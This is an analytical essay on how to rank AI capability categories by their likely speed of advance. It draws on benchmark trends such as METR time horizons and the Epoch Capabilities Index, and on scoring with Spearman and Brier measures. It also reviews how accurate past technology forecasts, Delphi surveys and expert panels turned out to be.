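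These measurements still rely partly on expert judgement, because someone has to determine how long the tasks take people. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. For one mathematics benchmark, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself. If every estimate in a domain is double the true time, AI's measured task length will also be doubled, but its doubling time won't change. If only the estimates for long tasks are too high, AI progress will seem to speed up when AI reaches those tasks.

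Lewis (2026) has a more basic objection in *General capability*. Test scores usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, and measuring the speed of progress requires knowing how much. Nobody knows whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks takes the same improvement in ability as going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. Lewis points out that if ability rose in direct proportion to task length, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it.

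I think this objection is right about ability in general, but it is weaker against a ranking that defines rapid advance as doublings of task length. Such a ranking is only meant to order the categories by task length. Readers still have to decide whether a doubling in driving matters as much as a doubling in mathematics.

### One factor behind many scores

Trends in different domains may have the same cause. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model a single number based on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on one scale. In the version that Epoch AI uses, the expected score is:

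score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 1, a model should score 27% when its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and 88% when its capability is two units above. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores.

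A single number per model is a good summary because models that do well in one field tend to do well in others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, so a model's rank in mathematics is almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test.

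Time explains part of this correlation, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task. The correlation could be much lower among models released in the same month.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation. The first component captured about half the variation and gave every major benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. Only one other component stood out from noise, and only slightly. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

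Much of the half that the first component leaves out looks like noise rather than real differences between categories. But many models lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using scores from similar models, which could make the scores seem to move together more than they do.

If one general factor drives most gains, the ranking of categories depends on the smaller changes specific to each one. Suppose general progress will add 10 units to every category over two years, and developments within each category will add 2 to A, add 1 to B and subtract 1 from C. The totals are 12, 11 and 9, so all three categories advance a lot. If experts' estimates of the category-specific changes are typically wrong by 2 units, their rankings will often be wrong.

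But scores can move together without moving at the same speed. If every new model beats the last at both mathematics and driving, the two rankings of models will match perfectly. Yet at METR's rates, the time horizon for mathematics would double nearly seven times in the time it took the one for driving to double once. Even with a general factor, organisers can still rank categories by how strongly each responds to general progress and how much each advances independently of it.

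The ranking also depends on why scores move together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations: a "deep" one, in which one underlying ability improves everything, and a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. If the deep explanation is right, a category's own funding and data programmes should matter little, and organisers should mainly ask how much the category will gain from better general-purpose models. If the contingent explanation is right, those programmes matter a lot, and a category could stall when developers stop funding it.

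Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The models that show the pattern most clearly date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may differ. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't been trained on, though it's hard to know what their training included.

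### Robotics and fields short of data

A defender of category rankings can reply that the remainder is large where it matters most. The benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch AI's first component cover subjects such as science, mathematics and coding, and none involves a physical robot. They show that abilities a model can use on a computer tend to improve together, but not that robots improve with them.

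Robots will probably lag because nobody has a stock of recorded robot movements comparable to the enormous amount of existing text that language models could learn from. Much of biology is also short of data. Driving is the best-measured physical task, and its doubling time was several times as long as those for mathematics and software.

Driving is only one example, and METR measured it using one company's software. A category that is far behind can still improve quickly, as computer use did, at about the same rate as software tasks. METR had too few domains with short task lengths to say whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. The reply seems right that a general factor measured on computer tasks isn't enough to tell how fast robotics will advance, but nobody has shown how much of robotics progress that factor leaves unexplained.

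Epoch AI added nine benchmarks in June 2026, in fields including cybersecurity, forecasting and research-level physics (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). More coverage of this kind will help, but no one can say how closely robotics and data-poor sciences follow the general factor until those fields have repeated tests of their own.

### Where no benchmark exists

Many categories have no usable trend. METR notes that its benchmarks mostly leave out the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects the task lengths AI can handle to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

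Experts can help by comparing an unmeasured category with a measured one. Organisers could ask, "Over the next two years, will AI for laboratory automation advance faster or slower than AI for computer use, and why?" This is easier than giving a score from 1 to 5, because the experts start from a known rate. They should probably assume "slower" unless they have a reason not to. Measured categories may advance faster than average because benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and mark, which makes them easy to train on.

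Experts may also know why a trend is about to change. On one computer-use benchmark, 75% of the failures examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. A trend line doesn't distinguish between causes of failure, but an engineer might know that a fix is close and expect a jump. Similarly, someone who knows how Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 became so good at cyber tasks could be a better guide than AISI's trend line to whether the next models will improve as much.

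Organisers can use the accuracy of past trend forecasts to decide where to spend experts' time. Klavans and colleagues suggest using scenarios and similar methods in fields where their forecasts were inaccurate. Organisers could start from the trend in categories such as software, where there is plenty of data, and save most of the panel's questions for categories such as robotics. If they show experts the trend before asking for scores, they shouldn't also add it to the final ranking as a separate criterion, because that would count it twice.

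## Testing rankings against what happened

Experts' scores and measured trends can produce different rankings of the same AI categories. To find out which ranking to trust more, organisers have to keep both until the forecast period ends and then compare them with what happened.

Before the forecast period starts, the organisers should write down the ranking, the date they will check it, and how they will measure each category's advance. They should also decide what to do if AI gets close to the top score on a test before the period ends, as it did on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

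### Comparing the predicted and actual order

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n categories without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the gap between a category's predicted rank and its actual rank, and Σd² is the sum of the squared gaps. This invented example has eight categories, like the biological index:

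| Category | Predicted rank | Actual rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| G | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| H | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The squared gaps add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/504, or 0.69.

That looks good, but a random order would get at least this far from 0 about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%, and with eight categories that takes a correlation of about 0.74. (This is a two-sided test, which counts orders that are strongly wrong as well as those that are strongly right.)

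One round is therefore weak evidence about a panel's skill, even if the panel fails the test. Suppose a panel has real but moderate skill, and its rankings would correlate with the outcome at 0.5 if there were enough categories to measure this precisely. With eight categories, roughly four times out of five its correlation would still fall below the 0.74 needed to pass.

Averaging results over several rounds makes it easier to distinguish a panel's skill from chance. The correlations that random rankings produce have a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.38 for eight categories. Averaging four independent rounds halves it, so an average correlation of about 0.37 would be enough. But four two-year rounds take eight years, and they may not be independent. If protein engineering leads every time for the same reason, a panel that keeps putting it first has made only one correct judgment.

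Organisers could instead split the field into 20 narrower categories, which would lower the threshold for a single round to about 0.45. The same problem arises, because narrow categories often advance together.

Spearman's correlation also gives a mistake at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the top. An institute that can study only three categories cares mostly about the top. In the example, it would have chosen A, B and C, which include two of the three categories that advanced fastest. Picking three at random would do at least that well 29% of the time.

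### Probabilities and baselines

If the experts also gave probabilities, organisers can score them with the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for a rapid advance and 0 otherwise. Experts expect the lowest penalty when they report the probabilities they actually believe. Suppose they gave categories A to H an 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 30%, 25%, 20% and 10% chance of a rapid advance, and only A, B and D met the definition. The score is 0.12, where 0 is perfect.

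If they had halved every probability, the order would be the same, so Spearman's correlation would still be 0.69, but the average penalty would rise to 0.19. Organisers need both measures because a panel can rank the categories correctly while being much too cautious about how fast they will advance.

Neither number means much without a baseline, a simple forecast that takes no expertise. For probabilities, the baseline could be the share of categories that advanced rapidly in the previous period. If that share was a quarter, a forecast of 25% for all eight categories would have a penalty of 0.25, so the experts did much better in both versions.

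The obvious baseline for a ranking is to assume that categories will advance in the same order of speed as last year. This can be hard to beat. Klavans and colleagues found that growth in research fields tends to continue, and the same may be true of AI capabilities. If last year's order has a correlation of 0.76 with the outcome and the experts' order has 0.69, the organisers would have had a more accurate ranking by reusing last year's.

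People have rarely compared these rankings with what happened. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed past forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, few came with a stated degree of confidence, and most had no baseline for comparison.

### When the ranking changes the outcome

Publishing a ranking can change what happens. If a government funds protein engineering because it ranked first, the field may advance faster as a result, and the ranking will look more accurate than it was. If the government restricts the field instead, the ranking may look wrong even though the experts judged it correctly.

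Forecasts sometimes influence what they predict. According to Kemp and colleagues, horizon scans of research on the Antarctic and Southern Ocean have directed funding and policy and helped form the basis of research roadmaps. Sarma and colleagues list this influence among the limitations of current AI forecasting.

Vanston, the chairman of a forecasting consultancy, argues that the best forecasts often don't come true because decision makers act to prevent what they predict. He has a point, but the argument is convenient for forecasters because it can excuse almost any miss. Organisers can make it harder to misuse by stating in advance what would count as a reaction to the ranking, such as a new budget or law that cites it.

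The organisers can also ask for conditional forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues recommend for a different reason, to show decision makers what their choices would change. An expert might give laboratory automation a 30% chance of a rapid advance if public funding stays level and a 45% chance if it doubles. The organisers then score only the probability for the funding level that occurred.

Another check is to compare the categories just above and just below a funding cutoff. If a funder supports the top three categories and the fourth scored almost as high as the third, those two should advance at similar speeds unless the funding makes a difference. A single ranking gives only one such pair, so it would take many rounds of ranking and funding to learn much.

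Feedback from funding probably has little effect within a two-year forecast, because new money takes time to produce results. Restrictions on who may run experiments or buy equipment can slow progress in a category sooner.

The National Academies, which advise the American government, say in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) that a successful forecast doesn't necessarily have to be accurate. That's reasonable if success means usefulness, since a warning is useful when it leads a government to prevent a disaster. But such a warning gives nobody a reason to believe the next one, so organisers still need to know how often their rankings are right.

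### Right order, wrong dates

Most research on past technology forecasts has checked events and dates, not rankings. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, early or late. The margin was 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

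Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that, by that rule, 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-term ones did. Of the nine characteristics that Fye and colleagues examined, only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a statistically significant difference. Expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

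Expert rankings by likelihood of rapid advance depend on timing, which a panel may be unable to predict. It may know that laboratory automation will succeed one day but have no idea whether the big gains will come in the next two years.

Mullins (2018) followed up this work in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which covered subjects such as population and energy as well as technology. Her team took 761 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. Under the same 30% rule, forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and forecasts from experts 16% of the time.

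That gap is weaker evidence for trends than it looks, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single document, Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study. The two groups of forecasts also covered different things. Those based on trends included a United Nations projection of urban population, which is probably easier to predict than an invention. Their success rate also varied, from 20% in one document on agriculture to 68% in one on space.

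Some of the 1964 forecasts were also strangely worded. One was that soldiers would be using a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Mullins's team assumed that it was probably misreading such forecasts. A panel deserves little credit or blame for a forecast whose meaning is unclear.

Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that longer forecasts were no less accurate. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The studies' different subjects may explain some of the disagreement. The rule for judging success is also more lenient for longer forecasts, allowing an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a 30-year one. If forecasters' errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, their success rate will stay the same.

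These success rates don't measure whether forecasters got the order right. Suppose a panel expects three inventions in 10, 20 and 30 years, and they arrive in 20, 40 and 60. All three forecasts fail the 30% rule, but the order is correct. If another panel expects three inventions in 10, 11 and 12 years and they arrive in 12, 11 and 10, all three forecasts succeed, but the order is backwards.

In the first pattern, which defenders of rankings hope for, everyone is wrong about the speed in the same way. Mullins's team recorded when predicted events happened, where it could, so somebody could use those records to test the order of the 1964 lists. This would be useful because the lists include some of the earliest expert rankings of AI capabilities.

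### Which fields kept up with the forecasts

Kott and Perconti come closer to comparing categories. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an American army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists scored the forecasts in the areas they knew, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". A technology counted as available if anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or started using one.

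The average score was 0.76, but it varied a lot by category:

| Category | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for visible targets | 0.50 |

The 38 forecasts in the top three categories, which are mainly about information, averaged 0.87, while the 43 in the other four, which are mainly about physical effects, averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti calculate that a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0044, or p = 0.035 if a half-true forecast doesn't count as correct).

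Most of the forecasts said that some technology would exist by 2020. A category's accuracy is therefore roughly the share of its expected technologies that arrived, and the table roughly ranks fields by how well they kept up with expectations. But the forecasters hadn't predicted this order. They expected sensors and guns to arrive by the same year, but the sensors arrived on time much more often. A ranking needs forecasting errors to be spread equally across fields, and on this evidence they weren't.

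The overall score of 0.76 is much higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts, mostly because Kott and Perconti accepted a technology that arrived at any time up to 2020, while Fye and colleagues required it to arrive near a particular date. Kott and Perconti also removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which made the forecasts bolder than the forecasters had intended. They published the scores two years before 2020, so they may have missed a few technologies that arrived in those last two years.

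They say a more serious limitation is that they didn't count new technologies that nobody had predicted. A panel can therefore score well by naming only safe bets. A ranking can similarly miss a category that advances quickly but isn't on the list, so when the period ends, organisers should check the "anything else" line as well as the named categories.

An older set of forecasts shows a similar split. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. About 80% were correct in computers and communication, but no more than about 50% were correct in any of the other eight fields.

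Open Philanthropy argues from Kahn and Wiener's wording that they probably expected 90–95% of the predictions on their list to come true. If so, they were moderately overconfident about computers and badly overconfident about nearly everything else.

Albright's explanation is that computing capability was already rising and costs falling steadily in 1967, and both trends continued. This seems plausible, and it suggests that a ranking is more trustworthy for categories whose trends have been measured for a long time. It also suggests that a panel may be too optimistic about a physical field even when it is about right on software.

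It isn't clear what this means for robotics. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were both more accurate than the rest, but they couldn't tell from their data why. This doesn't show that robotics advanced quickly, because a forecast of slow progress can also be accurate.

Coefficient Giving counts all three studies among the few systematic evaluations of long-range forecasts it could find, but says they have many of the problems it lists, such as vague forecasts. Still, all three found that forecasts about computers or information were more accurate than most. Because they used different forecasts, judges and rules, it is hard to dismiss this pattern as an accident of one method.

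### Lists without an order

Japan's national Delphi surveys are one of the longest records of expert forecasts. NISTEP, the Japanese government's science and technology policy institute, reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys have at least partly come true. The fifth survey dates from 1991.

Much of that 70% consists of topics that came true only partly. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), reports how each survey's topics had turned out about 20 years later. The share that had fully come true appears to have fallen from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth, while the share that had come true at least partly appears to have risen slightly, from 64% to 68%.

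The experts may have become worse at forecasting, or they may have started choosing harder topics. More topics fully come true as time passes. But according to NISTEP, the share that hasn't come true at all stays at 30%, which suggests that those topics were impossible within a few decades or stopped mattering.

NISTEP didn't compare the expected years with the actual ones, so its assessment doesn't show whether the topics came true in the predicted order. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes a newer assessment, which covers three surveys from the 1990s. The assessors look for published evidence that each topic has come true, ask experts about the unclear cases, and analyse why the others haven't come true.

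Researchers could compare those reasons with the obstacles that experts named in the original surveys to see whether the experts had identified the right ones. They could then use the result to decide how much weight to give the technical barriers criterion.

Horizon scans are harder to test because they usually don't include estimates of how likely each development is or how soon it might happen. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) used scientific papers and the news to track the 15 topics from their first conservation scan in 2009. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had attracted widespread attention and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three hadn't emerged.

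Although 11 of the 15 topics mattered at least moderately, which seems high for topics meant to be little known, the reviewers had no comparison group. If they had also followed the next 15 topics on the organisers' list, which narrowly missed selection, and 11 of those had mattered too, the selection would have added nothing.

Feedback is also a problem here, because the scan was meant to draw attention to these topics and the review measured success partly by how much attention they got. The reviewers also found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the issues and more involved in them, possibly partly because of the scan.

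The scan can't show whether its organisers could rank the topics accurately, because they didn't rank the 15 by importance, according to the British Ecological Society's *Horizon Scanning Reveals Issues of Conservation Concern for 2010*. If they kept their private scores from the time, those could provide an order to test.

### Experts against trend lines

Energy research has a more direct test of experts against measured trends. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies against the actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, and the researchers produced the others with simple models, using only the data available in various earlier years.

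The models used either Moore's law, under which costs fall by a steady percentage each year, or Wright's law, under which they fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. If costs fall 20% per doubling, a technology whose total production grows eightfold (three doublings) will cost 0.8³, or about 51%, of what it did originally.

The models did better than the experts overall. Their central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often. When Meng and colleagues made new forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', which is worrying because the experts' earlier ranges had missed more often.

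Every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Errors in the same direction could leave a ranking intact, but only if they are about the same size. A method that underestimated solar by a factor of five and wind by a factor of 1.2, for example, could rank them in the wrong order. A next step would be to rank the six technologies by forecast progress and by actual progress, then calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, although with only six technologies it would have to be about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

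Experts may be more useful if they are asked about a technology's characteristics instead. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex each part of a technology was and how much it had to be customised, then used past data on similar technologies to convert the answers into rates of cost reduction. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs.

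This supports the idea behind scoring criteria. Experts may know how complicated a machine is without knowing what it will cost in ten years, just as a protein engineer may know how much data the field has without knowing how fast it will advance. AI rankings mostly lack the important step, which is using past data to convert what experts know into a forecast.

The test is less demanding than it sounds, because wide ranges easily overlap with actual costs and the researchers checked the method on technologies whose costs had already fallen. A stricter test would use the method to rank technologies that are still new, then compare the ranking with what happens.

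### Have AI forecasters got the order right?

Forecasters have often been wrong about how fast AI would advance. Grey and Segerie (2025) say in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. These errors matter for a ranking only if they differ between categories, and there are signs that they do.

The clearest case comes from 2021 forecasts of AI benchmark scores, whose results the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt later reported. Scores were higher than forecast in mathematics but not in robustness, which is how well a system copes with inputs designed to fool it. Raising every forecast because of the mathematics result would have made the robustness forecast worse.

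The effect of this surprise on the ranking depends on what the forecasters had expected. If they already had mathematics well ahead of robustness, the surprise widened the gap without changing the order. If they expected similar gains, a ranking based on their forecasts would have missed a large difference between the two. Comparing two areas doesn't show much about how well forecasters can rank eight.

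Biosecurity experts made a different mistake when they predicted that AI would reach a virology milestone after 2030. AI had already reached it. Because they misjudged AI's current abilities, even a perfect understanding of future progress wouldn't have corrected the forecast. A ranking by expected time to milestone could have put virology behind categories that still had years to go.

A ranking by speed might also suffer, because experts who don't know the current state of a category probably don't know how fast it has been advancing either. Organisers can catch this before the forecast begins by asking experts a few questions about what current systems can do. Cooke's method weights experts by their answers to such questions, but here even a quick look at the answers would show who was out of date. The organisers could then give everyone the latest results before the second round.

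More recently, mathematics surprised forecasters again. In a 2025 survey by Murphy and colleagues, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought it would reach 90% on the first three tiers. AI has now almost completed the hardest tier, so it has very probably passed the experts' median forecast.

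The experts were closer than the public, but both groups expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred. To tell whether the experts misplaced mathematics relative to other fields, we would need to know whether their forecasts for those fields were equally slow, and many of those forecasts aren't about capability. For example, the median expert expected self-driving vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. Regulation or a shortage of cars could prevent that even if the driving software improves a lot.

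There is some weak evidence that experts can get a rough order right. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, who expected mathematics and programming to advance quickly and robotics more slowly. The prediction about mathematics looks right so far, but Hobbs and colleagues published in 2026, when some of the progress had already happened.

The simple baseline, which assumes that last year's fastest category stays fastest, would also have picked mathematics. In METR's comparison from the first half of 2025, competition mathematics was already the fastest category and driving was far behind. If the baseline gives the same answer as the experts, the result doesn't show that asking them was worth the effort. A better test would use cases where the two disagree, such as when experts say that a slow category is about to speed up.

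Outsiders can't yet test the Global Risk Index's category scores in any of these ways, because the public summaries omit the scores. Webster and colleagues could make a test possible by publishing the scores they gave in 2025, along with a way to measure each category's advance, before anyone collects the results. RAND's planned observatory could then supply some of the measurements.
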